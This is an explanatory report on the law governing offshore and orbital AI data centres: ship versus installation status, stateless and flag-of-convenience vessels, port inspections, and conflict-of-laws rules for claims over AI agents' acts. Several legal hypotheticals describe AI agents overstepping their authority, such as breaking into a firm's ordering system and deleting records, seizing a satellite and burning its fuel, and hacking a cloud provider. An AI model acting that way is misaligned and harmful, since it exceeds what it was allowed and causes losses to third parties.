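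Panthalassa, a company in Portland, Oregon, is the furthest along with hardware for the open ocean. Its latest machine, Ocean 3, is a steel vessel 170 feet (52 metres) long that was about to head out to sea in early December 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Floating power plant, AI data center to launch off Washington coast*. Waves push seawater up a pipe to spin a turbine. They also move the vessel, which steers itself without an engine, propeller or anchor. Ocean 3 generates about 30 kilowatts, enough for a few dozen AI chips at most. The Shanghai site has 800 times that capacity. Panthalassa plans a commercial version of about 200 kilowatts for 2027. OPB's *Vancouver gets a factory for floating wave-energy data centers* (2026) reports that the company raised more than $300 million in 2026 and opened a factory in Washington State that November.

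The table lists other projects, some reported in TechSpot's *The race to build AI data centers at sea faces rough waters* (2026) and the trade publications Offshore and MarineLink.

| Project | Status | Waters |
|---|---|---|
| HiCloud, Shanghai | Operating, 24 megawatts | Seabed near the Chinese coast |
| Barge in Stockton, California | Operating for several years | Inland port |
| Yokohama, Japan | Test until March 2027 | Beside a city pier |
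| Keppel, Singapore | Under construction, due in 2028 | Singapore |
| Panthalassa Ocean 3 | Pilot, about 30 kilowatts | Northern Pacific, hundreds of miles out |
| DeepGreen, Maine and Alaska | Has applied for US federal permits to study sites | Seabed near shore |
| Mocean Energy, Scotland | Concept, commercial use from 2030 | Far offshore, possibly in national waters |

These companies want cheap power, free cooling and distance from hostile neighbours, and they do not present the sea as a way around AI law. Mocean even tells governments that a site in their own waters would spare them from leasing another country's cloud. Panthalassa does hope to avoid delays, and The Jerusalem Post, citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that its vessel needs no permits because it has no anchor or cable. That may be true of seabed leases and grid connections, but if the vessel is legally a ship, a state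 still has to register it.

### Two attempts to escape regulation

In October 2023 Del Complex, a self-described AI company, announced the BlueSea Frontier Compute Cluster, a barge that would operate in international waters and become a sovereign state. It would carry 10,000 Nvidia H100 chips, a resident staff and a private security force. Tom's Hardware's *Del Complex Proposes Floating AI Data Centers in the Ocean* quotes the promise of AI training "free from regulatory oversight". The chips alone would draw about 7 megawatts, more than the output of 230 Ocean 3 vessels.

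BlueSea was almost certainly an artwork. Del Complex called itself an "Alternate Reality Corporation", and Tom's Hardware concluded that it did not seem to be a real company. Vice's page on the artist Sterling Crispin, *Sterling Crispin*, includes the magazine's story about the barge. Art Blocks' *Sterling Crispin* describes Crispin as a conceptual artist and software engineer. Some lawyers treated the plan as real, and their analysis is useful for any real successor.

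In 2000, the American entrepreneurs behind HavenCo, a hosting business, moved to a wartime anti-aircraft platform seven miles off the British coast (Grimmelmann, 2012, *Sealand, HavenCo, and the Rule of Law*). Roy Bates, a former pirate radio broadcaster, had occupied the platform in the 1960s and declared it the Principality of Sealand. HavenCo planned to host material there that other governments might censor.

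HavenCo attracted hardly any customers. Fluffeh's *The Fall of Data Haven Sealand* quotes Grimmelmann's explanation that governments do not care where people store their data if they can get hold of the people. The platform was also physically vulnerable, and HavenCo was at the mercy of Sealand's own rulers, because a company that rejects every outside court has none to protect it from its landlord. Grimmelmann wrote in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Sealand and HavenCo Part V* (2011) that the business took law "a bit too much for granted".

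HavenCo operated inside British territory. Britain had extended its territorial sea from three nautical miles to twelve in 1987, thirteen years before the servers arrived, and the platform was within the new limit.

### Ship, installation or artificial island

According to One Ocean Hub's *Ten things you need to know about State ocean jurisdiction* (2023), at any place in the ocean at least one state may or must exercise its authority. Which state depends on where the data centre is and what kind of object it is. The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea does not define "ship", "installation" or "artificial island". Lawyers usually reserve "artificial island" for land built up from sand or rock, and call a steel or concrete platform an installation.

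| Waters | Ship | Installation | Artificial island |
|---|---|---|---|
| Territorial sea, up to 12 nautical miles | Coastal state, with limits while a foreign ship is passing through | Coastal state | Coastal state |
| Exclusive economic zone, up to 200 nautical miles | Flag State, except on matters such as resources and pollution | Coastal state, if the purpose is economic | Coastal state, whatever the purpose |
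| High seas | Flag State | Probably the state that authorised it or whose company runs it | The same as for an installation |

In the territorial sea, the classification makes little difference. Foreign ships have a right of innocent passage, but passage must be continuous and expeditious, so a ship that stops there to run servers loses that right. Singapore's police could board a data barge tied to a jetty in Singapore even if it were registered in Panama.

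In the exclusive economic zone, jurisdiction can depend on whether a data centre is classed as an installation or a ship. *Surveying the Evolution from Offshore Data Centers to Autonomous Oceanic Computing* explains that an installation there needs the coastal state's authorisation. The state may set up a safety zone of up to 500 metres around it, and the owner must remove it after use. A foreign ship in the zone is generally under the jurisdiction of its flag state. In 2025 the Helsinki District Court dismissed a case against tanker officers accused of damaging undersea cables. Lloyd's List reports that the court found it had no jurisdiction because the ship flew the Cook Islands flag, even though the events took place in Finland's exclusive economic zone. The prosecutors appealed. If an AI agent on such a ship defrauded people in Helsinki, Finland could criminalise the fraud under its effects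 doctrine, but it could not normally board the ship to stop it.

Article 56 of the Convention also gives the coastal state sovereign rights over producing energy from the water, currents and winds of its zone. Canada could therefore demand a permit from a wave-powered Panthalassa data centre in its zone, even if the vessel was an American ship. Panthalassa would be turning the energy into a product for sale, so its case would differ from that of a sailing ship, which uses the wind to travel and needs no permit.

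The coastal state's authority also depends on an agreed boundary. CSIS, an American think tank, tracks steel structures that China has placed in the Yellow Sea where Chinese and South Korean claimed zones overlap. Two governments could each claim the sole right to license a data centre in such waters.

Article 87 of the Convention lets every state build installations on the high seas, with due regard for other users of the sea, but the Convention has no detailed rules about who controls them. McDonough Monroy (2023) infers from Articles 208 and 214, in *Floating Sovereign Tech Island Paradises*, that the state that deploys an installation has exclusive jurisdiction over it. Those articles deal with pollution from seabed activities and from installations already under a coastal state's jurisdiction, so they are a weak basis for a rule about the high seas. The operator's nationality is a stronger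 basis for jurisdiction, but it doesn't exclude other states connected to the installation. An installation fixed to the part of a continental shelf beyond 200 nautical miles is again under the coastal state's jurisdiction.

Picano and Niyato consider it unsettled whether a self-propelled computing platform is a ship. It navigates, and the research firm Sacra notes that Panthalassa's vessels can return to port, but it carries no cargo or passengers. American law might exclude it, since the US Supreme Court held in 2013 that a floating home was not a "vessel" because a reasonable observer would not think it designed to transport people or things. Still, something that crosses an ocean under its own control is better classified as a ship, because otherwise the rules on collisions and lights would not clearly apply to an object that other ships have to avoid.

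The United States has never joined the Convention, though according to *Maritime Transit and the High Seas* some American courts treat it as a statement of customary law. The Convention's rules on flags and the high seas also largely repeat those of a 1958 treaty to which the United States is a party.

### Why a platform cannot declare itself a state

Del Complex relied on the 1933 Montevideo Convention, which lists four requirements for a state: a permanent population, a defined territory, a government, and the capacity to enter into relations with other states. A barge with a resident staff and a chief executive might seem to meet the first three.

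A platform at sea would have difficulty qualifying as a state because it lacks territory. In 1978, a man who said he had acquired Sealand's citizenship asked a court in Cologne to recognise that he had lost his German citizenship. The court held that Sealand, a man-made platform, was not part of the earth's surface and so could not be a state's territory. The Convention on the Law of the Sea supports the same conclusion. Under Article 60, artificial islands and installations do not have the status of islands and have no territorial sea, and Article 89 bars states from claiming any part of the high seas. McDonough Monroy adds that no state has ever recognised Sealand.

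Declaring independence would also leave the owner worse off, because other governments would not recognise the new state's flag and would treat a ship flying it as stateless.

### What other states may do to a stateless ship

Under Article 110 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea, a warship may board a foreign ship on the high seas if there are reasonable grounds to suspect it has no nationality. The officers may check its papers and, if they remain suspicious, search the ship. Article 92 lets states treat a ship as having no nationality if it sails under two flags and switches between them for convenience.

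Lawyers disagree about what the officers may do once they have confirmed that the ship is stateless. McDonough Monroy takes the broad view that every state may then enforce its laws on board, and some courts have agreed. In 1948 Britain's Privy Council upheld the seizure of a ship bound for Palestine, reasoning that freedom of the seas belongs to ships entitled to fly a state's flag. In 1982 an American appeals court called stateless vessels "international pariahs". Supporters of this view mainly argue that seizing a stateless ship wrongs no flag state, and that an owner could otherwise escape all control by giving up the ship's flag.

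On the narrower view, the warship's state also needs a connection to the ship or the conduct. The Convention expressly allows states to seize pirate ships and to arrest people for unauthorised broadcasting, but for stateless ships it provides only for a visit. The people on board still have nationalities, and their governments may object to a foreign prosecution. This reading fits the text better, but the ship could escape enforcement if no state with a connection is willing to act.

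How this disagreement is resolved determines whether a navy may only inspect an AI data centre's papers or may also shut down its servers. In practice, the navy's government would often have a connection to the data centre, because the owner was one of its nationals or the agents on board had harmed its residents.

A stateless installation is harder to deal with, because Article 110 covers only ships. Article 109, on pirate radio, covers both ships and installations. It lets a state prosecute those responsible for unauthorised broadcasts from the high seas if the public in that state can receive them. But it applies only to radio and television, so it does not cover an AI agent that answers one customer at a time. Governments could write a similar rule for computing if unflagged platforms became common.

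### Flags of convenience and false flags

A company that wants lenient supervision would do better to register its ship in a lenient state than to sail without a flag. A flag of convenience is the flag of a state that registers foreign-owned ships, usually with low taxes and few conditions. Using one is legal, and several of the largest such registers are well run. The *Saiga* judgment established that other states cannot reject a ship's flag just because the ship has little connection to the country that granted it.

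A ship can have very little contact with the country whose flag it flies. Oceana's *Whose Flag is it Anyway?* used satellite tracking data to study Panama's fishing fleet in 2024. Only 0.24% of the fleet's apparent fishing took place in Panama's exclusive economic zone, and only 3.1% of its 1,433 port visits were to Panamanian ports. The data omit ships that don't broadcast their position, but the figures suggest that Panama's inspectors rarely see these boats in Panama.

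The tankers that carry Russian oil despite Western sanctions show how easily an owner can change flags. Brunila's *Flags of Deceit* analyses 797 sanctioned ships using data from February 2026. The median ship had flown three earlier flags. To measure the flow between registers, the paper divides each ship among its past and current flags. The table gives the resulting weighted ship counts, rounded.

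| Flag | Ships gained | Ships lost |
|---|---|---|
| Panama | 157 | 57 |
| Russia | 80 | 4 |
| Sierra Leone | 62 | 5 |
| Cameroon | 52 | 3 |
| Liberia | 38 | 95 |
| Marshall Islands | 4 | 70 |
| Malta | 1 | 50 |

Older open registers such as Liberia, the Marshall Islands and Malta lost ships, partly because sanctioning governments pressed some registers to remove them. Many owners re-registered their ships in Russia or in newer registers with weaker checks, though Panama still gained the most. Cameroon has since begun removing ships too. The data do not record the order in which a ship held its earlier flags. They also cover only ships already under sanctions, so they are no guide to shipping in general. But they show that pressure on one register can simply move ships to another. A floating data centre could change flags just as easily without moving its servers.

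A ship flying a false flag is stateless, because the state named on its papers never registered it or the supposed register does not exist. In January 2026, American forces seized the tanker Bella 1 in the North Atlantic after a long chase, during which it acquired a Russian registration and a new name. The US government regarded it as stateless because it had flown a false flag. Russia protested that no state may use force against a ship properly registered elsewhere. gCaptain's *Sanctions, Seizures and the Limits of Maritime Visibility* explains that the United States needs much more evidence to seize a ship than to sanction it, including proof of a deliberate attempt to evade sanctions, and that investigators spent months documenting the Bella 1's behaviour.

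### Port inspections

Governments partly compensate for lax flag States through port State control, the inspection of foreign ships in port. A state has sovereignty over its ports, so its officials do not need the flag State's consent. They check a ship's certificates, equipment and crew against international conventions and can detain it until the owner repairs serious defects. Regional groups of port authorities share their results and inspect ships more often if they sail under flags with bad records. Some groups can ban a repeatedly detained ship from all their members' ports.

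Port inspections work well against ships that need to trade, but less well against tankers that transfer their cargo at sea and avoid strict ports. A data centre has no cargo to land. Inspectors also check for faulty lifeboats and missing certificates, and do not examine what an AI agent has been doing for its customers.

A port state could also admit a floating data centre only if the owner identified the operator and handed over logs of the agents' activity. This would be legally safer than prosecuting the owner in port for what the agents did on the high seas, which the Norstar judgment may forbid.

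### What the operator still needs on land

Governments can most easily enforce their laws against the company and its staff. Panthalassa's headquarters and factory are in the United States, so American courts and regulators can reach it wherever its vessels are. Balloun (2015), in *U.S. Law Enforcement Admiralty Jurisdiction Over Seasteads*, warns people who want to found communities at sea that the United States exercises broad power over the high seas. Parts of federal criminal law expressly cover ships there that belong to American citizens or companies. A company could move its headquarters to a friendlier country, but it would then be subject to that country's law, and its engineers and managers would still be subject to the law wherever they lived.

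Chips come from a handful of suppliers. American export controls cover the most advanced chips, and a seller has to know who will receive them even if the destination is a barge. Super Micro, an American server maker, is an investor in Panthalassa. Servers also fail and become outdated within a few years. Kshetri points out that if one computer breaks in a sealed underwater module, the owner may have to raise the whole module. Floating platforms are easier to service, but the spare parts and the repair crew still come from a port.

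The network may be the quickest thing for a government to cut off. Panthalassa's vessels communicate through Starlink (King, 2026, *Panthalassa's floating, wave-powered data centre technology*). SpaceX depends on American licences and, as Brazil showed, on revenue in other countries. An undersea cable must come ashore in some state, and cable companies face lengthy permitting rules, according to testimony to the House Homeland Security Committee (2025). If the operator used a rival satellite network, it would still have to deal with a government, though a different one.

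Customers are also in some country's territory, and many national laws apply to services used by people there, even if the service is run from elsewhere. Picano and Niyato conclude that an offshore platform "is not a data haven", because legal duties depend on the operator and the people whose data it handles. For some customers, a platform at sea is legally worse than a data centre on land, because China and Vietnam require certain data to stay within their borders and a platform on the high seas cannot lawfully process it.

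Britain used ties of this kind against pirate radio. A 1967 statute made it an offence for British people to work for the offshore stations, supply them or buy advertising on them. This let Britain act against the stations without sending the navy to board them. Most had closed by the time the law took effect, but Radio Caroline kept broadcasting until the following March, when a Dutch company it owed money to towed its ships away.

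## Which court and which law decide a private claim over an agent's acts?

A private claim over an AI agent's acts usually goes to a court where the defendant is based or where the loss occurred, and the location of the agent's hardware rarely matters. Courts can therefore settle most claims over an agent in orbit or at sea with the rules they already use for other cross-border disputes. Those rules work less well if the loss also occurs outside every state's territory. A claimant who wins may still collect nothing if courts in the defendant's home country refuse to enforce the judgment.

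The rules of conflict of laws, also called private international law, determine whether a court can hear a case, which country's law it should apply, and whether other countries will recognise and enforce the judgment. Courts often apply another country's law. They choose the law by a connecting factor, a fact that ties the claim to one country, such as the place of damage. Other rules determine regulators' powers over foreign AI agents.

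### The main rules in the European Union

The EU's Brussels I Recast regulation of 2012 determines which courts can hear a case. Article 4 lets a claimant sue a defendant in the member state where it is domiciled. A company is domiciled where it has its registered seat, central administration or principal place of business. For torts, which are civil wrongs other than breaches of contract, Article 7(2) adds the courts of the place "where the harmful event occurred". The European Court of Justice interpreted the same wording in an earlier treaty in 1976, in a case about salt that a French mine had discharged into the Rhine. It held that the claimant could sue either where the defendant had acted or where the damage occurred. Both articles cover only defendants domiciled in the EU. For other defendants, each member state's courts mostly follow their own national rules.

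The Rome I regulation of 2008 determines which law governs a contract. Article 3 lets the parties choose the law. If they don't, Article 4 generally selects the law of the country where the seller or service provider has its central administration. When a business targets a consumer's country, it may still choose another law in its terms, but under Article 6 the consumer keeps the mandatory protections of their home country's law.

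The European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 864/2007 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2007), known as Rome II, determines which country's law governs torts. Under Article 4, the court applies the law of the country where the damage occurs, regardless of where the defendant acted or where indirect consequences follow. If both parties are habitually resident in the same country, that country's law applies instead. A court may depart from either rule if the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country. Article 14 lets the parties choose the governing law after the damage has occurred, and businesses may also choose it beforehand in a freely negotiated agreement.

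Article 5 of Rome II has a special rule for damage caused by products. Unless both parties live in the same country, the court takes the first of these countries in which the product was on the market:

1. the country where the injured person lived
2. the country where somebody acquired the product
3. the country where the damage occurred.

If the defendant could not reasonably have foreseen that such a product would be sold in that country, the law of the defendant's own country applies. Rome II does not cover defamation or privacy violations, so each member state uses its own rules to choose the law when an agent publishes a false accusation or leaks medical records.

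### The main rules in the United States

An American court first needs personal jurisdiction, meaning power over the defendant. A company can be sued on any claim in the states where it is "at home", normally where it is incorporated and where it has its headquarters. Elsewhere, a court can usually hear a claim only if the company deliberately dealt with that state and the claim arises from or relates to those dealings.

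Each U.S. state has its own method for choosing which law applies. Some still apply the law of the place of injury to torts, but most weigh the connections and interests of the states involved. California's courts ask whether the laws differ, then whether each government has an interest in applying its own law. If both do, the court applies the law of the government whose interest would suffer more if its law were not applied.

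In *Hurtado v. Superior Court* (1974), a Mexican man had died in a road accident in California, and Mexican law limited the damages his family could recover. The defendants lived in California, so the state's Supreme Court found that Mexico had no interest in limiting what they paid a Mexican family. The court applied California law, which had no such limit.

### A purchasing agent causes loss to a German buyer

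A manufacturer in Stuttgart hires a Singapore firm to buy parts. The firm uses an AI agent built by a California developer and runs it on a satellite registered in Luxembourg. The manufacturer asks for 1,000 valves, but the agent orders 10,000 and wastes €400,000. The manufacturer sues the Singapore firm for breach of contract.

For the tort claim, suppose instead that the manufacturer has never dealt with the Singapore firm. The agent is buying valves for a competitor and breaks into the manufacturer's ordering system in Stuttgart to look for suppliers. It deletes the order records, and the factory stands idle for several days, again costing €400,000. The table gives the likely results.

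| Claim | German court | California court |
|---|---|---|
| Contract, against the Singapore firm | Singapore law, if the court can hear the case | Probably cannot hear the case |
| Tort, against the Singapore firm | German law | Probably cannot hear the case |
| Tort, against the California developer | Probably German law | California law, unless German law differs and Germany has the stronger interest |

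#### The contract claim

The Singapore firm has no domicile in the EU, so Articles 4 and 7 of Brussels I Recast do not apply. Under Germany's national rules, the manufacturer could sue where the firm had to perform its obligation, which may well be Singapore. The manufacturer could also sue in Germany if the firm has assets there and the dispute is connected closely enough to Germany.

The firm's standard terms will probably give Singapore's courts exclusive jurisdiction. A German court would then normally have to decline the case under the 2005 Hague Convention on Choice of Court Agreements, which binds both the EU and Singapore.

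If a German court does hear the claim, it will apply Singapore law, regardless of where the satellite is registered. The terms probably specify Singapore law, and Article 3 of Rome I gives effect to that choice. Without such a clause, Article 4 leads to the same result because the service provider is in Singapore.

The answer would change if the buyer were a consumer in Stuttgart and the firm advertised its service in Germany. She could then sue at home under Brussels I Recast and keep the mandatory protections of German consumer law. The answer could also change if the Singapore firm sold the valves itself. Germany and Singapore are both parties to the United Nations convention on international sales of goods, so the convention would then apply unless the contract excluded it.

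A California court would probably dismiss the claim. The Singapore firm bought its model from a California company, but the manufacturer's complaint is about a promise the firm made to a German customer. If the firm had agreed to be sued in California, the court would normally respect a clause choosing Singapore law, because the firm's home country has a substantial relationship to the contract. Without a clause, the court would usually start from California law. A party that wanted another country's law would have to show that it differed from California's and that the country had an interest in the case. However, a California statute requires courts to interpret a contract under the law of the place where it is to be performed.

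#### The tort claim

A German court could hear the tort claim against both the Singapore firm and the California developer because national rules allow a claimant to sue where the damage occurred. If a Luxembourg company operates the satellite, the EU rules apply to it, and the manufacturer could sue it in Luxembourg under Article 4 of Brussels I Recast or in Stuttgart under Article 7(2). The claim against it would be weak if it only rented out a processor.

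Under Article 4 of Rome II, German law applies to the claim against the Singapore firm because the deleted records were on a machine in Stuttgart, even though the agent was running in orbit. The claim against the developer may come under the product rule in Article 5, although it is unclear under Rome II whether software is a product. If the developer sells the model in Germany, German law applies under Article 5 too.

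In the original case of the 10,000 valves, the manufacturer would gain little by calling its complaint a tort, because Article 4 of Rome II allows a court to apply the law that governs a closely connected contract between the parties. That would again be Singapore law.

California's courts can hear the claim against the developer because the company is at home there. The developer may ask them to leave the case to a German court, since the damaged system and most of the witnesses are in Germany. American courts give less weight to a foreign claimant's choice of court than to a local one's. If the case stays in California, California law applies if it is more generous to the claimant, for the same reason as in *Hurtado*. If German law is more generous, both governments have an interest in applying their own law, and the court has to decide whose interest would be harmed more if its law were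 not applied. The injury in Germany favours German law, while the developer's design work in California favours California law.

#### Where does a financial loss occur?

The tort example is fairly easy because the agent damaged something at a known address. If it had caused only a financial loss, the place of damage would be harder to identify. In *Universal Music* (2016), a lawyer's drafting error made a Dutch company overpay for shares in a Czech one. The European Court of Justice held that the company could not sue in the Netherlands merely because it had paid from a Dutch bank account.

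An Australian court took a broader view in a 2021 trademark dispute, treating an Australian company's economic loss as occurring in Australia, as Svantesson explains in *AI and Private International Law*. On that approach, a company can nearly always sue at home. The European approach protects defendants from courts they could not have expected, but it leaves the victim of an online agent less sure where to sue.

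The defendant's act can be just as hard to locate. Svantesson gives the example of an Italian company whose servers are in the United States and Singapore and whose staff train the model from India and Nigeria. He doubts that anyone but a lawyer would look for a single place of training. When Getty Images sued Stability AI in London over the training of an image generator, it had to prove where the training took place. It eventually dropped the training claim because it had no evidence that the training took place in the United Kingdom.

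### Will another country enforce the judgment?

A judgment from a court in one EU member state is enforceable in the others with few formalities. If the Singapore firm has a bank account in France, the manufacturer could use a German judgment to collect from that account.

Singapore's courts would probably not enforce the German judgment in the tort case. For money judgments from countries without a special arrangement, they require that the defendant was present in the foreign country or submitted to its courts. A firm that has no office in Germany and ignores the German lawsuit meets neither condition. The damage in Stuttgart gives the German court jurisdiction under German rules, but Singapore's courts do not accept it as a ground for enforcement.

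The manufacturer may therefore do better to sue in Singapore from the start. Singapore's courts still generally require a foreign tort to be actionable under both Singapore law and the law of the place where it occurred, here Germany. In the contract case, if the terms choose Singapore's courts, the Hague Convention also makes those courts' judgment enforceable in Germany.

California is more willing to enforce foreign money judgments. A statute generally requires its courts to recognise them, with exceptions that include cases where the foreign court lacked personal jurisdiction. The California developer could argue that it had too few ties to Germany for a court there to have jurisdiction over it. That argument would be difficult to make if it sold the same model to German customers.

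Svantesson observes that states readily claim jurisdiction over online disputes but are reluctant to enforce one another's judgments. The location of the defendant's assets could therefore matter more to the manufacturer than any of the rules on applicable law.

### When the damage occurs where no state is sovereign

Suppose the agent takes control of a German company's satellite and burns all its fuel, so the satellite is lost. The German company sues the Singapore firm. Article 4 of Rome II requires the court to apply the law of the country where the damage occurred, but this damage occurred in orbit, which is not part of any country. The same problem arises if an agent wrecks a ship on the high seas.

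The European Commission's 2003 proposal for Rome II would have treated a ship on the high seas as part of the territory of its state of registration, but the final regulation has no such rule. Courts have mostly applied either the law of the flag or their own law to cases at sea.

#### The law of the flag

In *Lauritzen v. Larsen* (1953), a Danish sailor had joined a Danish ship in New York and suffered an injury through negligence while it was in Havana harbour. He sued in New York under an American statute on injured seamen. The US Supreme Court considered seven factors:

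- where the wrongful act took place
- the ship's flag
- the sailor's nationality or domicile
- the shipowner's nationality
- where the parties made the employment contract
- whether a foreign court was accessible
- the law of the court hearing the case.

The court applied Danish law. It gave "cardinal importance" to the flag and little weight to the place of the accident, because a ship passes through many countries' waters. Cuba had sovereignty over the harbour, so the case did not involve a gap in territorial law, but the court's reasoning applies at least as well on the high seas.

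Courts do not always apply the law of a ship's flag. In *Hellenic Lines v. Rhoditis* (1970), a Greek sailor was injured on a Greek-flagged ship in New Orleans. The owner was also Greek but lived in the United States and ran the business from New York. The Supreme Court applied American law, reasoning that the company's real base of operations counted for more than the flag. The *Saiga* judgment bars other states from ignoring a ship's nationality, but a court in a private lawsuit can still give it little weight.

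#### The English rule for collisions

The law of the flag gives no clear answer when ships with different flags collide. English courts have traditionally applied what they call the general maritime law, which in practice means English maritime law. In *Davidsson v. Hill* (1901), a Norwegian sailor died when a British ship negligently collided with his on the high seas. The court allowed his family to claim under the English statute on fatal accidents, although he was a foreigner on a foreign ship.

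This rule always produces an answer, but it lets the claimant influence which law applies by choosing the court. The 1910 convention on collisions reduces the problem, because many maritime countries now divide losses in much the same way. No similar convention covers private claims over satellites. It is also unsettled how far the older English rule survives under Rome II, which the United Kingdom kept after leaving the EU.

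#### Antarctica and *Smith v. United States*

In *Smith v. United States* (1993), the court did not fill the gap. A carpenter working for a private contractor at an American base in Antarctica had died after falling into a crevasse on a hike. His widow sued the US government under the Federal Tort Claims Act for failing to warn him. The Otero family later used the same Act when space debris hit their house.

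The Act makes the government liable according to the law of the place where the negligence occurred, but it excludes claims "arising in a foreign country". The Supreme Court held that Antarctica is a foreign country for this purpose, even though no recognised state governs it, so the widow received nothing. The judges reasoned that a court would otherwise have to apply the law of a place that had none. Justice Stevens dissented and warned that negligence in outer space would raise the same problem.

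The decision has limited force in a dispute between private companies because the court was interpreting a statute that lets people sue the government, and American courts read such statutes narrowly. The majority said that courts might have filled the gap if Congress had clearly intended to cover Antarctica. But a claimant who relies on a statute tied to the "law of the place" could face the same obstacle.

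#### Which law should apply to the lost satellite?

A court could most easily extend the law of the flag to satellites. If the lost satellite is on Germany's register, the court would treat the damage as having occurred in Germany and apply German law. This fits the Outer Space Treaty, which gives the State of registry jurisdiction over the satellite, and the parties can check the register in advance.

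After a sale in orbit, though, the State of registry may have no connection to the current owner. *Rhoditis* would then support looking at the place from which the owner runs the satellite. A court could reach the same result under Rome II's exception for a manifestly closer connection. If both companies had their central administration in Singapore, Singapore law would apply under Rome II as the law of their common residence, without either step.

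When two satellites damage each other, registration may again point to two different laws. Applying the court's own law would treat both companies alike, but each would have a reason to file first in a court whose law favoured it. A contract that named the law in advance would be better, and operators that already exchange orbit data could add such a clause to their agreements.

### Which person is responsible for the agent's acts?

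Once a court has chosen the law, it still has to connect what the agent did to a person or company. This is easiest in contract law. UNCITRAL (2025), the United Nations body for international trade law, offers a Model Law on Automated Contracting that countries can enact as national law. Under Article 5, a contract is not invalid merely because no human reviewed the steps an automated system took to form it.

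Article 7 attributes the system's action to a person. The parties can agree on a procedure for deciding who that is, for example in the rules of an online marketplace. Otherwise, Article 7 attributes the action to whoever "uses the system for that purpose", even if the outcome was unexpected. According to the accompanying guide, a court may consider who deployed the system, who controlled its settings, who benefited, the type of contract, and the usual practice between the parties.

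In the 10,000-valve case, these factors suggest that the order to the supplier is attributable to the German manufacturer. The manufacturer asked for the valves and was to receive them, and the Singapore firm was acting on its behalf. The manufacturer may therefore owe the supplier the full price and have to recover the loss from the Singapore firm. The Model Law leaves that second claim to other law. As UNCITRAL explains, attribution identifies the person behind an output but does not decide who is liable.

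Article 8 may give the manufacturer a defence. The supplier can't rely on the order if the manufacturer could not reasonably have expected it and the supplier knew or should have known this. A supplier that had sold the manufacturer 1,000 valves every year might have been expected to query an order for 10,000.

National laws still differ. Kern, in *From Code to Consent*, reports that the prevailing view in Germany treats AI as its user's tool, so the user is bound if the order looks genuine to the seller. Citing Article 10(2) of Rome I, she warns that a company may always rely on its own country's law to deny that it agreed to a contract. But the article applies only if judging the company's conduct by the contract's law would be unreasonable, and a company that sent out an agent to place orders would struggle to show this. Her warning about formalities is stronger, because an order placed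 entirely by an agent may not meet the writing requirement that some countries, including Viet Nam and Argentina, have kept for international sales.

#### Singapore's discussion paper

*Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026), from Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), collects the views of a working group of local lawyers, academics, officials and company representatives. Most members thought contract law and negligence could deal with many cases, but the group expected victims to have trouble proving which company in the supply chain had caused a loss.

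In *Quoine v B2C2* (2020), a technical failure led trading programs to sell cryptocurrency at about 250 times the market rate. The exchange tried to undo the trades by arguing that the other side had known of the mistake. The majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software and upheld the trades. The dissenting judge would have asked whether a reasonable trader would have seen an obvious error. The programs always responded to the same input in the same way, but an AI agent may do something its programmer never considered, so IMDA leaves open whether the majority's test would work for AI agents.

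The group also considered an agent that hacks a cloud provider to get the details it needs from its user's account to book a popular class. Negligence law normally requires the type of harm to be foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. For instance, a company that should have foreseen that its trading agent might lose other people's money may be liable even if the agent loses it in a surprising way. Some members argued that companies already know that agents behave unpredictably and so accept the risk. Others doubted that the company supplying the agent was closely enough connected to the cloud provider to owe it a duty of care. The paper does not resolve who should pay if everybody took reasonable care, and it leaves the overlap with foreign law for later work.

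These difficulties do not affect the German manufacturer's contract claim, because the Singapore firm promised to buy the right number of valves. The firm's terms could still disclaim responsibility for unexpected actions. The working group noted that Singapore law already limits some disclaimers, but left open how far disclaimers should go for AI agents.

#### The English legal statement

In July 2026, the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group that promotes the use of English law for technology, published a non-binding statement on liability for AI harms. The statement does not cover the formation of contracts by AI. Whittaker, who belonged to the statement's expert group, summarises its conclusions in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?*

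Under English law, an employer can be liable for an employee's wrongs without being at fault itself. The statement concludes that this doctrine does not extend to AI, because only a legal person can commit the original wrong. An employer can still be liable if a human employee wrongfully uses an agent. A business that carelessly deploys an agent can also be liable for its own negligence.

The company that built a general-purpose model is unlikely to be liable for uses it could not foresee. If English law applied to the tort example, the manufacturer would therefore have a better claim against the Singapore firm than against the California developer. According to Law Gazette, the statement warns of "liability gaps" where claimants cannot prove why an autonomous system made a decision. Whittaker adds that courts can relax the usual test, for example by asking whether a company materially contributed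 to the damage.

Few cases have yet tested these conclusions. Solicitors Journal found no court decision directly about an AI agent's liability, although courts have long attributed the acts of automated machines to the people and companies using them.

### The new EU Product Liability Directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive makes it easier for some victims to claim against developers. Member states must write it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products placed on the market after that date. According to Solicitors Journal, it expressly treats software and AI systems as products, whether sold separately or built into a device. The manufacturer is liable if a defect causes damage, even if the victim can't prove anyone was careless.

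The Directive also lets a court order the company to disclose evidence. If technical complexity makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the court can presume that the product was defective or that the defect caused the damage, but only if the victim shows this is likely. Companies remain responsible for defects they introduce through later updates. A model built into another company's agent can count as a component, so the model's developer may be liable alongside the company that supplies the finished product.

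The German manufacturer cannot use any of this, because only natural persons can claim. The Directive covers death, injury, damage to property and loss of data. It excludes property used only for work, data used even partly for work, and purely financial losses. A Stuttgart resident could have a claim if her agent deletes her family photographs, but not if it buys her the wrong holiday.

The Directive has no rule for choosing the applicable law. It applies through the law of a member state, so a court must first decide, under Rome II or a similar rule, that such a law governs the claim. This is usually simple if the victim lives in Germany and the developer sells its product there. If English law applies instead, the claimant probably has no equivalent claim for pure software. The statement concludes that the United Kingdom's product liability statute probably covers only physical goods.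 The Law Commission, which advises on reform of English law, plans to review that statute.

In 2020 the European Parliament proposed a separate regulation on liability for AI, which *Private International Law and Artificial Intelligence* describes as including a new conflict-of-laws rule. It would have applied where an AI system caused harm in the EU. The European Commission proposed a narrower directive in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025. Businesses and victims of purely financial loss therefore still depend on contract law and national rules on fault.

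### What the Hague Conference has left open

The Hague Conference on Private International Law (HCCH), an intergovernmental organisation with 93 members, drafts treaties on these questions. In January 2026 its permanent staff listed what remained unresolved for AI and automated contracting. HCCH's *Private International Law Aspects of the Digital Economy* (2026) raises these questions:

- how to locate the parties to an automated contract
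- which connecting factors to use if the contract names no court or law
- whether traditional ideas about where parties form and perform a contract still work for automated transactions
- how existing treaties and regulations apply to disputes over AI
- what to do when countries regulate automated contracts differently
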